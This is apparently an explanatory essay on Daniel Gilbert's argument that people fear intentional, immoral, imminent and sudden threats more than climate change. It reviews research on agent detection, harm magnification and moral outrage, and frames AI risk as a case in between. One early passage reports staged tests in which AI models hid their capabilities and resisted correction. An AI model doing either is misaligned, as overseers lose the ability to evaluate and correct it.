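# Why hostile agents alarm people more than impersonal hazards, and where AI risk falls

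## Gilbert's argument that the brain responds to enemies and not to warming

Psychologists who study risk perception, or how people judge dangers, have long puzzled over why a danger that kills many people can cause less public alarm than one that kills few. In a 2006 newspaper essay, *If only gay sex caused global warming*, the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people react strongly to threats that are intentional, immoral, near in time and sudden, and that global warming leaves them calm because it is none of these.

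Gilbert was writing about terrorism and the climate, but his argument also bears on artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that advanced AI systems could come to act against the people who built them, and it is unclear whether the public will react to that prospect as it does to an enemy or as it does to the weather. The essay reached people with this worry within three days of publication. James Hughes sent it to a mailing list on existential risk (risks to the survival of humanity), and Tyler Emerson forwarded it to SL4, a list about the Singularity, the idea that machines more intelligent than people will transform the world.

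An *agent* is anything that people take to have goals and to act on them, such as a person, an animal or, for some, a machine. An *impersonal hazard* is a source of harm that nobody aims at anyone, such as a flood or a disease. A warming climate is also impersonal, even though people burn coal deliberately, because they burn it for heat and power and the warming is a by-product. Official definitions can blur this distinction. IADC Lexicon's *Intentional Hazard* reproduces the US Department of Homeland Security's definition of an intentional hazard as harm that comes from a deliberate or planned action, which, read literally, could include burning coal.

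A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not want, whether or not it is malicious. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted by ASIS International, uses the word similarly but also includes conflict with what society at large intends. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno describes staged tests in which AI models hid their capabilities and resisted correction, and cautions that such behaviour is not evidence of malice. A misaligned AI might therefore seem to people like an agent without being an enemy in the way a terrorist is.

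### The essay of 2 July 2006

The essay began with a call from an editor at the Los Angeles Times, as Gilbert recounts in *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (Random House, 2006), a post on the blog for his book *Stumbling on Happiness*. The editor asked why people weren't "freaking out" about global warming if it was as devastating as Al Gore said. The editor had already rejected the explanation that people ignore the future, since they quit smoking and save for retirement. Gilbert writes that he had perhaps never consciously considered the question before, and that the answers came quickly.

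Gilbert opens by warning of an "attack" on the World Trade Center site, meaning that melting ice sheets will flood lower Manhattan. He considers this more likely in the next few decades than a terrorist with a shoe bomb on an airplane, though he gives no figures for either. He complains that the US government will nevertheless spend billions of dollars that year to prevent terrorism and essentially nothing to prevent warming. He attributes the difference to four features that terrorism has and warming lacks.

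Gilbert begins with intention. He writes that global warming "lacks a mustache", meaning that it has no villain. He argues that because humans are social mammals who depend on knowing what others want and plan, they attend to other people's intentions above almost everything else. Anthrax therefore worries us more than influenza, because anthrax attacks are deliberate, even though anthrax kills roughly no one each year and influenza kills between a quarter and half a million people. He adds that if lightning had brought two airplanes down on a New York skyscraper, few of us could name the date.

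The next feature is immorality. Insult and disgust move people to act, and warming provokes neither. Gilbert observes that all societies have moral rules about food and sex but none about atmospheric chemistry. Americans rail against flag burning, though it endangers nobody. The essay takes its title from Gilbert's joke that millions would protest in the streets if gay sex or eating kittens caused climate change.

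Gilbert argues that the brain also responds more strongly to threats that are near in time. A person ducks a baseball within milliseconds because brains have been moving bodies out of the way of objects for several hundred million years. The ability to foresee danger is much newer, a few million years old by Gilbert's estimate. It leads people to floss and save for retirement, but it is unreliable, and Gilbert compares it to software still in beta testing.

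The last is suddenness, by which Gilbert means a fast rate of change. This differs from nearness, since a danger can be near and slow (a leak that is already under way) or distant and sudden (an asteroid that will strike in a century). If the hum of a refrigerator rose in pitch over several weeks, nobody in the kitchen would notice. Los Angeles drivers only grumbled as traffic thickened over decades, but he thinks the same increase in a single day would have shut down the city.

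Gilbert has repeated the argument for almost two decades with little change in substance. Zuckerman (2007), in *Pop!Tech*, reports a conference talk in which Gilbert summarized the features with the acronym PAIN, for personal, abrupt, immoral and now. In a 2014 talk in Athens, *It's the end of the world as we know it*, Gilbert described them with four words that begin with I.

| Feature | Example in the 2006 essay | PAIN | The four I's |
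|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Anthrax worries people more than influenza | Personal | Intentional |
| Immoral | Flag burning provokes outrage | Immoral | Immoral |
| Near in time | People duck a baseball | Now | Imminent |
| Sudden | Drivers accept traffic that thickens slowly | Abrupt | Instantaneous |

Harm can be personal without being intentional, a distinction that will matter for machines. A stranger who trips and knocks into you, for example, means no harm. Gilbert uses a similar example in Pushkin's podcast episode *Why We're Better With Some Threats Than Others (An Earth Month Re-Run)* (2025), saying that we forgive someone who stumbles into us but hit back at someone who shoves us. He thinks the intention to harm, not just the presence of an agent, raises the alarm.

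### The argument in steps

With the jokes removed, the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped the human brain to respond to the threats that our ancestors faced, above all a man with a stick.
2. Those threats were intentional, immoral, near in time and sudden.
3. A threat with these features therefore alarms people today, and a threat without them does not, however likely or large it may be.
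4. Terrorism has all four features and global warming has none.
5. So terrorism alarms people more than global warming does, although warming is the likelier disaster.

Gilbert started from step 5. The editor had already noticed that people were calm about warming, and the earlier steps are meant to explain why. They gain support only if they explain it better than the alternatives do, and Gilbert considers none in the essay. One is that cutting emissions is expensive, and the benefit to any one country depends on what the others do. Gilbert gives another in the podcast that Pushkin produced, where he says people understand that warming is far too big for anything they do today to make a difference, and most don't know what they could do. That sense of helplessness would explain the calm even if the brain had no special sensitivity to enemies.

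Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because whether warming has the features depends partly on the observer. In the 2019 radio interview *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains*, Chang pointed out that some farmers were already losing crops. Gilbert replied that these were exactly the people now up in arms, as the theory predicts. The reply is fair, and it makes the theory testable. His answer about the activist Greta Thunberg, who presents warming as a wrong that older people have done to the young, is less convincing. He told Chang that her approach obviously works, since nobody could name another 16-year-old whose speech they were discussing. That shows that she has won attention, but not that her listeners have become more alarmed about the climate.

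### Likelihood times magnitude

Gilbert's complaint that we worry about the wrong things needs a standard for the right ones. He credits it, in the conversation that Pushkin recorded, to the French mathematicians Pascal and Fermat: ask how likely a threat is and how bad it would be. Harvard Gazette's *Right choice but not the intuitive one* (2012) reports him giving the same rule for choices in general, as the odds of getting what you want and how much you value getting it. Official practice is close to this. FEMA's *Definitions* has the US government describing risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, which depends on its likelihood and its consequences. For a single threat with probability *p* and a loss *m* if it happens, the rule comes to

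expected loss = *p* × *m*.

A hypothetical town faces two dangers (the numbers are invented). One is a bomb plot for this month. The police put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100, and an explosion would kill 200 people, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 200 = 2 deaths. The other danger is that summers will slowly grow hotter until, thirty years from now, the heat begins to kill people. The chance of this is 1 in 2 and the toll would be 400, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 400 = 200 deaths, a hundred times as many. But the bomb plot has all four of Gilbert's features and the heat has none, so the town council will presumably focus on the bomb plot.

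If the council discounted future deaths at 3 per cent a year, the expected toll from the heat would still be about forty times that from the bomb. The council would divide the toll in thirty years by 1.03 to the power of 30, which is about 2.4, so the 200 expected deaths would count as roughly 82. Many people would reject giving later deaths less weight.

The rule supports some of our fears more than Gilbert allows. A terrorist who succeeds may try again and, unlike lightning, may learn from the first attempt. An attack is therefore evidence about the likelihood of further attacks, and a careful user of the rule would take account of it. Gilbert's figure for anthrax has a related weakness, because a toll of roughly zero in an ordinary year is a poor guide to the expected loss from a weapon whose whole danger lies in the rare year when somebody uses it on a large scale. None of this justifies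 neglecting influenza, which kills on a huge scale every year, but extra fear of an enemy is not automatically an error.

### What terrorism and warming cannot show

The largest gap in Gilbert's argument is that terrorism and warming differ on all four features at once, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters.

Terrorism has all four features and warming has none, so together they cover only two of the sixteen possible combinations. Several theories fit both cases equally well. Intention alone might cause the alarm, each feature might add a little alarm of its own, or people might react only when all four are present. These theories imply different reactions to intermediate cases, such as an earthquake, which is sudden but has no culprit, or a company that knowingly leaks poison into a river over decades, which has a culprit but is slow. In the Athens talk, Gilbert says that we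 respond to threats with the features and find it hard to care about threats without them, which leaves such cases open. AI risk is also an intermediate case, since it has some of the features and lacks others.

The features also overlap. Gilbert concedes in the Pushkin episode that immorality is "very intertwined" with intention, because moral harms come from agents. He used his favourite environmental example, an oil spill, to illustrate moral outrage in the podcast and suddenness in Athens. A big spill has a culprit and happens in a day, so it can serve as evidence for either feature.

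Oddly enough, the essay contains the remedy. Several of its jokes are thought experiments of the right design, in which Gilbert holds the threat constant and changes one thing about it. The same traffic arrives in a day instead of over decades. The same warming comes from eating kittens, which adds disgust without adding anybody who wants the planet hotter. In Athens he did it with oil: a thousand barrels in one day make us angry, and one barrel a day for a thousand days does not. Here the company and the quantity stay fixed and only the speed varies. What is missing is data, since Gilbert supplies the public's reaction from his own imagination. The essay is an opinion piece, which ran in the newspaper's opinion section, and it reports no experiment. (The Athens talk does mention laboratory work on electric shocks and unfair offers.)

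Gilbert's comparison of anthrax with influenza supports his argument better than his comparison of terrorism with warming. Influenza returns every year, so nearness in time can't explain much of the difference in worry. But influenza is also more familiar than anthrax, and familiarity might reduce fear whether or not there is an enemy.

One of Gilbert's own examples fits his theory poorly. He opened the Athens talk with a London society of 1896 whose members wanted to prevent premature burial. They wrote editorials and lobbied for expensive laws, although the danger was close to nil. They feared an honest mistake, because doctors of the time could not always tell the nearly dead from the dead. Horror at a particular way of dying was apparently enough to alarm them without an enemy.

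### Three things "alarm" can mean

Gilbert's essay also treats worry, national priority and government spending as one thing, though a researcher would have to measure them separately because a hazard can rank high on one and low on another. He asks why we are "less worried" about warming, imagines that a war on warming would be the nation's "top priority" if a dictator were behind it, and offers government spending as proof of the difference.

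- *Stated concern* is how worried people say they are when a survey asks about a named threat.
- *Issue priority* is how high people place that threat among all the problems they want dealt with.
- *Action* is what people and governments do, for instance how they vote, what they buy and where they put public money.

A person can tell a pollster that warming worries her a great deal, rank it below rent and hospitals, and change nothing about how she lives. These responses are consistent, and whether she counts as alarmed depends on which one is measured. Journalists, like Gilbert, treat them as interchangeable. A TIME article excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science goes from a "solid majority" of 69 per cent straight to the question of why we aren't doing anything, and then presents Gilbert's answer.

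Gilbert's position shifted between the measures. In 2006 he tried to explain why people worry less about warming. Eight years later, in Athens, he granted that problems like warming do worry and concern us, but said they don't produce nausea, disgust or a sense of insult. A survey showing that people worry about warming would not count against this later version, because the theory would then be about outrage and what it makes people do. The earlier version is easier to refute. Public spending is the hardest of the three measures to interpret under either version, since budgets reflect lobbying, existing agencies and the price of available remedies as well as voters' feelings.

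## Detecting agents and judging intended harm

Gilbert's point about intention is that people attend to other agents above almost everything else, and that they take a harm more seriously once they believe somebody meant it. Either claim could be true without the other, and psychologists test them with quite different experiments. The evidence that intention changes how people judge a harm is stronger than the evidence that people evolved to notice agents first.

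### Why false alarms can be worth their cost

Suppose a woman on the savannah hears a rustle in the grass, which may be a lion or the wind. Running from the wind would waste a little energy, but ignoring a lion might kill her. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) argues that natural selection shaped the body's defences for choices like this, which is why pain, coughing, vomiting and anxiety so often start when little is wrong. Similarly, people accept a smoke detector that goes off for burnt toast because one that ignored toast might also miss a fire.

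The rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of ignoring a real danger. Assume for the moment that running costs nothing when there really is a lion. If the woman runs, her expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If she stays, it is *p* × C_miss. Running is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss,

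which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for running is a 1 / (1 + 1,000) chance of a lion, or 1 in 1,001. Suppose a certain kind of rustle comes from a lion once in 500 times. A person who hears it should run every time, even though there will be no lion in 499 of every 500 cases.

Nesse's version of the rule allows for the energy an animal uses in running even when there is a lion. The animal should respond whenever *p* exceeds the cost of responding divided by the cost of the attack. In his example, fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack is counted as a loss of 10,000, so the animal should flee from any noise with more than a 1 per cent chance of being a lion. The two formulas agree if C_miss means the extra loss from a miss compared with a correct alarm, here 9,900 calories. Nesse infers that 99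 per cent of responses will be false alarms, but that holds only for noises at the threshold, because the animal will also flee from noises that are much more likely to be lions. The more clearly a lion sounds different from the wind, the fewer false alarms the same level of safety requires.

In 2000, the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss made a related argument, called error management theory, to explain mistakes in how men and women read each other's minds. *Religion and Morality*, a paper on the psychology of religion, gives the general principle that where one kind of mistake repeatedly had worse consequences than another, natural selection should favour minds that avoid the worse kind.

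The formula has no term for agents, so it applies equally to impersonal hazards. Suppose a rumble upstream may be a flood or distant thunder. If a needless climb up the hill does 1 unit of harm and drowning does 1,000, the threshold for climbing is again a 1 in 1,001 chance of a flood. The usual illustrations often involve impersonal hazards too. One is a smoke detector, and *The Agential View of Misfortune* (2024), which discusses why people blame bad luck on sorcery, explains the idea with a test for lung cancer, where missing a tumour is worse than causing a needless scare.

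So the error-cost rule predicts that animals will be easily alarmed, but it doesn't by itself explain why enemies should alarm them more than floods. Perhaps overlooking an agent harmed our ancestors more, relative to a false alarm, than overlooking a flood did. Or perhaps agents needed closer watching because they can change course suddenly.

### Animals in flickering photographs

In *Category-specific attention for animals reflects ancestral priorities, not expertise*, New, Cosmides and Tooby (2007) defend the *animate monitoring hypothesis*, which holds that human attention keeps returning to people and animals, whatever a person is doing. They reason that other people and animals were predators, prey, mates and rivals to hunter-gatherers and, unlike trees, could change their minds or direction in a fraction of a second.

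Their test relies on the difficulty people have noticing changes when something briefly interrupts their view. In each of 70 scenes, participants watched a photograph alternate with a copy in which one object had changed, with a brief blank screen between them, and looked for the difference. The changing object was a person, an animal, a plant, a movable thing such as a stapler or a fixed one such as a windmill. In the first experiment, participants took about 3.0 seconds on average to find a change in a person or an animal and 4.8 seconds for the other objects. They found 90 per cent of the changes to people and animals and 65 per cent of the others. A repeat of the experiment gave nearly the same figures.

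New and colleagues argue that a lifetime of watching other people does not explain this advantage. City dwellers also learn from childhood to watch vehicles for their own safety, yet participants in a further experiment with 96 scenes were still slower and less accurate with vehicles than with people and animals. They found a small, drab elephant every time, but a larger, bright red minivan against a similar background only 72 per cent of the time. The advantage vanished when the researchers turned the photographs upside down or blurred them, which suggested that participants had to recognize an animal before it could draw their attention.

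The experiment had a flaw, though. Each object appeared in its own photograph, and the photographs of animals may have been easier to search. Hagen and Laeng (2016), in *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, checked this with the original pictures. They first repeated the experiment with 56 people recruited online, who again found animals faster than artefacts, in 2.7 seconds compared with 4.2. Then they replaced the animals with artefacts in the same places, such as a pram for a dog in a backstreet and an anchor for a fish under water. A new group of 55 people also found the artefacts in 2.7 seconds.

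Hagen and Laeng had expected to strengthen the original finding, and they write that the results surprised them. In computer-generated scenes, animals had the advantage in one set of pictures, and artefacts had it when the two swapped places. Inverting or blurring the larger set of photographs did not remove the advantage, which undercuts the earlier evidence that recognition was responsible. Hagen and Laeng did not replace the people in the photographs, so the finding about people, who matter most to Gilbert's argument, still stands, though the same flaw could explain it.

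Later work gives the hypothesis mixed support. *Animate monitoring is not uniform* (2023) reports that in a visual search task, people picked out mammals faster than other animals, but picked out those other animals no faster than inanimate objects. This result fits poorly with a hypothesis about anything that moves by itself. *Animals Do Not Induce or Reduce Attentional Blinking* reports that people identified animals more accurately than other things in a rapid stream of pictures, but that the animals had no effect on the attentional blink, the brief lapse in noticing that follows a first target.

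More recently, experimenters used an image generator to make pictures that look like a dog in one orientation and a boot when rotated, so that both consist of the same pixels. People found a target about a tenth of a second faster when it was an animal among objects or an object among animals than when everything was of the same kind. The visual system therefore seems to sort animals from objects. But the result combines the two cases, so it isn't evidence that animals get priority.

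Even perfect results in these tasks would be far from enough to establish Gilbert's conclusion. People can find a pigeon on a screen without fearing it, and a bias that lasts a second or two may have little to do with what they worry about for years.

### The hyperactive detector

According to a bolder hypothesis, people also detect agents who are not there. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that mistaking a predator for a tree in the wind was more dangerous for our ancestors than the reverse mistake. The psychologist Justin Barrett gave the name *hyperactive agency detection device*, or HADD, to the mental mechanism that supposedly resulted. It would lead people to see figures in the stars. In a broader version of the idea, which *Religion and Morality* also describes, it would lead them to suspect that somebody is behind events with no obvious cause. Researchers have used HADD mainly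 to explain belief in gods and spirits, though *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (2025) also applies it to how people see language models.

HADD would only partly support Gilbert's argument. If people over-detected agents everywhere, they should also suspect a culprit behind floods, heatwaves and global warming. Gilbert's argument requires people to be sensitive to agents but also fairly good at telling when there is none.

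The evidence for the device is thin. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, showed 74 Polish speakers short animations of white dots. Half the animations showed twelve dots moving like the joints of a walking person, and the other half showed the same dots scattered across the screen. The researchers hid these dots among 24 to 192 other moving dots, and participants pressed a key to report whether they saw a walker.

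People became more reluctant to report a walker as extra dots made the picture murkier, whereas they should have reported more walkers if HADD existed. They were readier to report one when they expected it. The researchers had told one group that 75 per cent of the animations contained a walker and the other group that 25 per cent did, when the true figure was 50 per cent for both. The gap between the groups' responses was widest when there were the most extra dots.

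Szymanek and colleagues read this as support for a rival account, *predictive processing*, in which the brain weighs its expectations against sensory evidence and relies more on expectations when the view is poor. On this account, a man sees a prowler in a dark alley because he expected one. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* cites an experiment as evidence for over-detection, but the result fits predictive processing at least as well. People reported letters or faces in over a third of images that were pure noise, though only after a suggestion that some might be there.

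The Polish result has two limitations. Expectation had no detectable effect on the 26 participants who guessed the study's purpose before the halfway point, and a wrong key press in a laboratory has no harmful consequences, so the error-cost rule gives no reason to over-detect walkers. The experiment is evidence against a mental device that automatically registers an agent whenever the view is poor, but it doesn't rule out the more modest idea that people err towards seeing an agent when missing one would be dangerous.

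Some evidence points the other way. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* (2022) reports that believers in the supernatural were more inclined to see a human figure in displays that contained none. But Szymanek and colleagues found that such belief by itself did not predict how readily people said yes.

### The same loss, done on purpose

The experiments on how people judge harm don't depend on this evolutionary history. They keep the damage the same and vary what the person intended. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, psychologists at Princeton University, published the best-known set in 2013 in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*.

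In one study, 80 people read about the head of a profit-sharing company who made a poor investment that cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that it was an honest mistake, and others that he did it deliberately so that the employees would work harder for profits in future. They all rated the harm to the employees on a scale from 0 to 100. People who thought the investment was deliberate rated the harm 39 per cent higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*. This is *harm magnification*, the tendency to judge the same damage as larger when somebody intended it.

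Readers who rate the harm of the pay cut higher when the boss has cheated his employees could be right. Those employees have lost some trust as well as some money, and they may reasonably fear that he will do it again.

The other studies in the paper rule out that reply, because participants had to estimate a sum that has a correct answer. They read about a town with a severe water shortage, then saw the damages appear on a screen in quick succession, such as $80 to replace medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total. In the version that Scientific American reports, 55 people took part and the true total was $2,862. Those who thought the shortage was unintended guessed $2,753 on average, about 4 per cent too low. Those who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose guessed $5,120 on average, 79 per cent too high.

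Participants had to guess because the figures went by too fast to add up. With a printed list and a calculator, presumably nobody would be off by $2,200, so the effect concerns impressions of damage. But most people also rely on impressions when they judge the cost of a terrorist attack or a hurricane.

Sources disagree about the unintended version of the story. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident, while the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes a drought. The difference of about $2,200 measures the effect of intention alone if the comparison was with an accident. If it was with a drought, only one story involved a person, so some of the difference might come from having anyone to blame at all.

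Ames and Fiske tried to eliminate the error. They paid people for accuracy, but the overestimate persisted. They also let people punish the man separately through punitive damages, the extra money that a court can award against a wrongdoer. People still inflated the compensatory damages, which should cover only the loss itself, even though courts assume that jurors can keep the two kinds of damages separate.

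The 2013 paper attributes the whole effect to a wish to blame. The difference between the groups disappeared once the analysis controlled for how strongly people wanted to blame the man. That kind of analysis cannot prove that the wish to blame came first, since people might want to blame him more because they think the damage is larger.

Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, therefore set out to measure how much people want to blame someone, as distinct from how much they think he deserves it. They adapted methods from animal research, where scientists gauge how much an animal wants something by what it chooses and how hard it works. In one experiment, people who had read about an intended harm chose to blame, condemn and punish over other appealing tasks more than people who had read about an unintended one. In another, the researchers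 measured how much effort people put into blaming, how fast they did it and how long they kept it up. Although the anger behind the desire to blame raises separate questions, the link between that desire and harm magnification looks sound. However, the samples of 80 and 55 are small, and because the follow-up comes from the same two researchers, an independent replication would add more to the case than another study of theirs.

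Intention can even change how people see the victim. Scientific American also describes experiments by Adrian Ward and other researchers at Harvard University and the University of Pennsylvania, in which people read about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state, and a nurse who cut off her food supply. Readers thought Ann had more of a mind when the nurse did this intentionally than when she did it by accident. The researchers also told stories in which the victim was a corpse or a robot, and people thought these victims were more aware, too, if somebody had mistreated them. Since a corpse's condition gives no reason to think it is more aware, people seem to have first judged that a wrong was done and then inferred a victim who could suffer from it.

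### Electric shocks from the next room

Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, asked whether intention also matters to the person who gets hurt, and not only to readers of a story, who have nothing at stake. They recruited 48 people and analysed results from 43, excluding four who had grown suspicious and one who had not followed instructions.

Each participant met a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, and then sat alone. On some trials a screen showed two tasks, judging the pitch of tones or rating the discomfort of an electric shock to the wrist, and the partner in the next room chose one for the participant. In one group the partner chose the shock, while in the other the partner chose the tones, but the researchers had told participants that the computer would deliver the opposite of the partner's choice and that the partner did not know this.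 Both groups saw the choice and its outcome on the screen beforehand, so they knew when to expect a shock.

The two groups rated practice shocks from the computer about equally. On a seven-point scale, the group that then got intended shocks rated them 3.62 on average, while the group that got unintended shocks rated them 3.00. The unintended group also grew used to the shocks, as people normally do with repeated pain, but the intended group did not.

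The design fits Gilbert's distinction between a stumble and a shove unusually well, because a person's choice caused the shock in both groups and only the purpose differed. If an agent's presence were all that mattered, both groups should have given the same ratings.

The difference is fairly large, about 0.7 standard deviations, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 43 people. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100. Participants also reported their own discomfort, so those who thought their partner was being nasty may have felt more pain or may just have complained more.

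*Social redistribution of pain and money* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2015) describes a related experiment in which a partner's kindness reduced pain but meanness did not increase it, which was only half of what the researchers expected. Twenty-five people in London each shared a batch of 24 shocks with an unseen partner, and sometimes chance and sometimes the partner decided how many each got. When the receivers got 6 shocks and the partner took 18, they rated the shocks about 0.65 points lower on a ten-point scale if the partner, rather than chance, had decided the split. When they got 18 and the partner took 6, their ratings were the same whether the partner or chance had decided.

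This experiment differed from Gray and Wegner's, so the results need not conflict. Story and colleagues suggest that after 18 shocks in a row, more shocks would hardly have felt more intense, so meanness could not add anything either. The difference in the partners' motives may matter more. The partner in London who handed over 18 shocks was sparing himself, whereas Gray and Wegner's partner had nothing obvious to gain from choosing the shock. People may react to spite more than to selfishness. In an earlier study that Story and colleagues cite, people rated deliberate pain as less severe when they believed that the other person was inflicting it to earn them more money. Whether a deliberate act makes pain worse apparently depends on the motive behind it.

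### Caused by humans, but not intended

Selfishness and spite belong to a wider range of cases. Oil can reach a beach in at least four ways.

| How the oil gets there | Did people cause it? | Did they foresee the harm? | Did they want the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake opens a crack in the seabed | No | No | No |
| A captain misreads a chart and hits a rock | Yes | No | No |
| A company keeps using a tanker that it knows leaks | Yes | Yes | No |
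| A saboteur opens the valves | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Global warming resembles the leaking tanker, because most of those who cause a lot of it now know the consequences. Gray and Wegner compared something like sabotage with something like the captain's mistake, so their result doesn't show how people would judge the company. The pay cut comes closer, because the boss wanted more work from his employees and used their loss to get it. But nobody uses the harm from warming even as a means to something else.

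*Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments comparing harm by humans with harm by nature. People judged an oil spill more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had, even though the same number of birds died. The researchers attribute this to the *affect heuristic*, the habit of judging a hazard by the feeling it evokes, and in their data those feelings accounted for the whole difference. People also rated nuclear power more negatively than solar power when given identical information about the risks of each, so a bad feeling about a technology can affect how people judge new facts about it.

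*The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* (Siegrist and Berthold, 2024) cites further experiments with the same result. In one, 185 people, mostly students, compared ten pairs of equally severe mishaps, such as burns from lightning and burns from a downed power line. More people thought the man-made version was more dangerous in every pair except the burns. More people also found the lightning scarier than the power line, but on the whole they still preferred the lightning burns. A second group of 91 people held somebody more responsible for the man-made version in nine of the ten pairs. The pairs were not perfectly matched. One compared poison ivy with formaldehyde, for example, and people may know far more about one than the other.

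This dislike of man-made harm may have little to do with agents. Siegrist and Berthold asked 531 people in Germany how far they agreed with statements about nature, such as one saying it would be in ideal balance without humans. The more people agreed, the greater the risk they saw in pesticides, preservatives and other man-made hazards. The link with natural hazards such as lightning was weaker. Someone with this outlook objects to pesticides because they are unnatural, and would object just as much if nobody were to blame. The survey can't show that the outlook causes the worry, but the outlook could explain people's reaction to the dead birds without any special sensitivity to enemies.

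The two bodies of research predict different reactions to climate change. If alarm depends on intention, people should treat warming much like a natural disaster, because nobody is trying to heat the planet. If human causation is enough, people should judge warming from coal more harshly than the same warming from a brighter sun. Siegrist and Berthold found that people with a Romantic view of nature saw greater risk in climate change, which fits the second prediction. Gilbert's comparison with terrorism can't show which prediction is right, because terrorism is both intended and human-caused.

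Experimenters could easily test this directly by describing the same heatwave, with the same death toll, and attributing it to a natural cycle, to ordinary emissions, to a company that hid what it knew, or to an enemy who had found a way to heat the city. If people judged the harm larger only when an enemy caused it, Gilbert's essay would be right that warming alarms people less because it has no villain. If they judged it larger in every version except the natural cycle, their beliefs about the cause of warming would matter more than Gilbert supposes.

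### Harm done and harm to come

Almost all of these experiments concern harm that has already happened, such as the employees' lost pay and the dead birds. Gilbert wants to explain alarm, which is about future harm, so applying these findings to it is a guess.

Ames took that step when he told Scientific American that governments which overestimate the damage from terrorism might have fewer resources left for other harms such as global warming. In the hypothetical town, the bomb plot had an expected toll of 2 deaths and the hotter summers one of 200. If intention inflated the bomb's toll by 79 per cent, the size of the effect in the water study, the council would treat it as about 3.6 deaths, and the heat would still be some 56 times worse. Harm magnification on this scale would distort the town's priorities only slightly. It could change which of two similar-sized dangers came first, but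 it cannot by itself explain why anyone would attend to the bomb and ignore the heat.

The calculation assumes that an effect on sums of money carries over to deaths, which may not hold. Intention might also affect the probability half of the rule, making an attack seem likelier than it is. The water studies could not detect this because the shortage had already happened, so its probability was not in question.

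An experiment on alarm would have to ask about the next shortage, for instance how much the town should spend to prevent it. It would also have to keep the odds of another shortage the same for both groups, because a man who has diverted a river once may try again, as a terrorist may after an attack. Extra spending against the man would show that intention itself had raised the alarm only if the experimenters told both groups that the chance was, say, 1 in 20, and both groups believed it.

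## Moral outrage and harms without a culprit

In the essay on the Random House blog, Gilbert calls moral emotions the brain's "call to action", and he thinks that warming doesn't arouse them. This explains the calm about warming only if people feel little anger about it and would do more if they were angrier. But many people are already angry about warming, and the evidence that anger would produce more action is mixed.

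### From a wrong to a wish to punish

Suppose a woman finds dead fish all along the river near her house. If she learns that a hot week used up the oxygen in the water, she may be sad or worried, but she has nobody to be angry with. If she learns that a factory emptied a tank into the river at night to save on disposal fees, she gets angry, blames the manager and wants him fined. This is *moral outrage*, anger at a wrongdoer with a wish to blame or punish. Harm magnification may add to her outrage by making the damage look larger, even though the same number of fish died in both cases.

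*Emotional reactions to climate change*, which compares four European countries, describes a model in which outrage, guilt and shame depend on a judgement that somebody is to blame. In this model, people feel these emotions when they attribute an environmental risk to human causes.

The steps may not always come in that order. In The Believer's *An Interview with Jonathan Haidt*, the psychologist argues that people judge first and reason afterwards, largely to convince others and themselves that they were right. On this view, the woman might be furious before she knows what killed the fish and then settle on the nearest factory. If anger can come first, the lack of an obvious villain may not limit anger about warming so much, because people may find one for themselves.

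### Outrage where nobody is hurt

Gilbert's examples of immorality, such as flag burning, mostly involve offence rather than harm. Haidt has used such cases in experiments, including a person who wipes a toilet with a national flag and another who has sex with a chicken carcass before eating it. These stories give people a strong sense that the act is wrong, though the reaction is hard to justify rationally.

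Outrage at a harm is aimed at its cause, but outrage at an offence would reduce a harm only if the offence also caused it. People angry at the factory want to stop whatever is killing the fish, so if they succeed, the fish live. In Gilbert's joke about eating kittens, the crowds would march to save the kittens, and this would help the climate only because the joke makes eating kittens the cause of warming. Hardly anyone is disgusted by the real causes, which include driving to work and heating a house.

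People also differ in what they consider an offence. *Climate Change Is Morally Repugnant*, a blog post written in reply to Gilbert, objects that he treats immorality as a fixed property of a threat. Someone who thinks homosexuality is wrong will readily believe that it is dangerous, just as someone who already thinks the modern economy is unjust will readily believe that it is wrecking the climate. The post suggests that this happens because alarm about a danger helps to justify policies people already wanted, and because people prefer to think of a thing as entirely good or entirely bad. If this is right, a link between moral disapproval and alarm about warming doesn't show that the warming caused the disapproval.

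### Markowitz and Shariff's six challenges

*Climate change and moral judgement*, a 2012 paper by Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff of the University of Oregon, reviews research on why warming does not register emotionally "as a wrong that demands to be righted", a phrase quoted in Grist. The paper lists six challenges.

| Challenge | What it means | Related feature in Gilbert | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
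| Abstractness and complexity | Seeing warming as a wrong takes slow, cold reasoning | None | Even highly educated people mispredict future greenhouse gas levels |
| Unintentional action | Nobody heats the planet on purpose | Intentional | People judge intended harms more severely than unintended ones |
| Guilty bias | People play down their own part to avoid feeling guilty | None | Research on how people defend themselves against guilt |
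| Uncertainty | Vague forecasts leave room for wishful thinking | None | People behave more selfishly when outcomes are uncertain, and misread forecasts optimistically |
| Moral tribalism | Campaigners appeal to liberal values and neglect conservative ones | Immoral, in part | Research on the moral values of liberals and conservatives |
| Distance | The victims live far away or in the future | Near in time, in part | An inference from how people treat outsiders |

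The list omits suddenness, and its most important addition is guilty bias. Gilbert's essay covers threats with and without a villain, but with guilty bias the person judging the threat is also its culprit.

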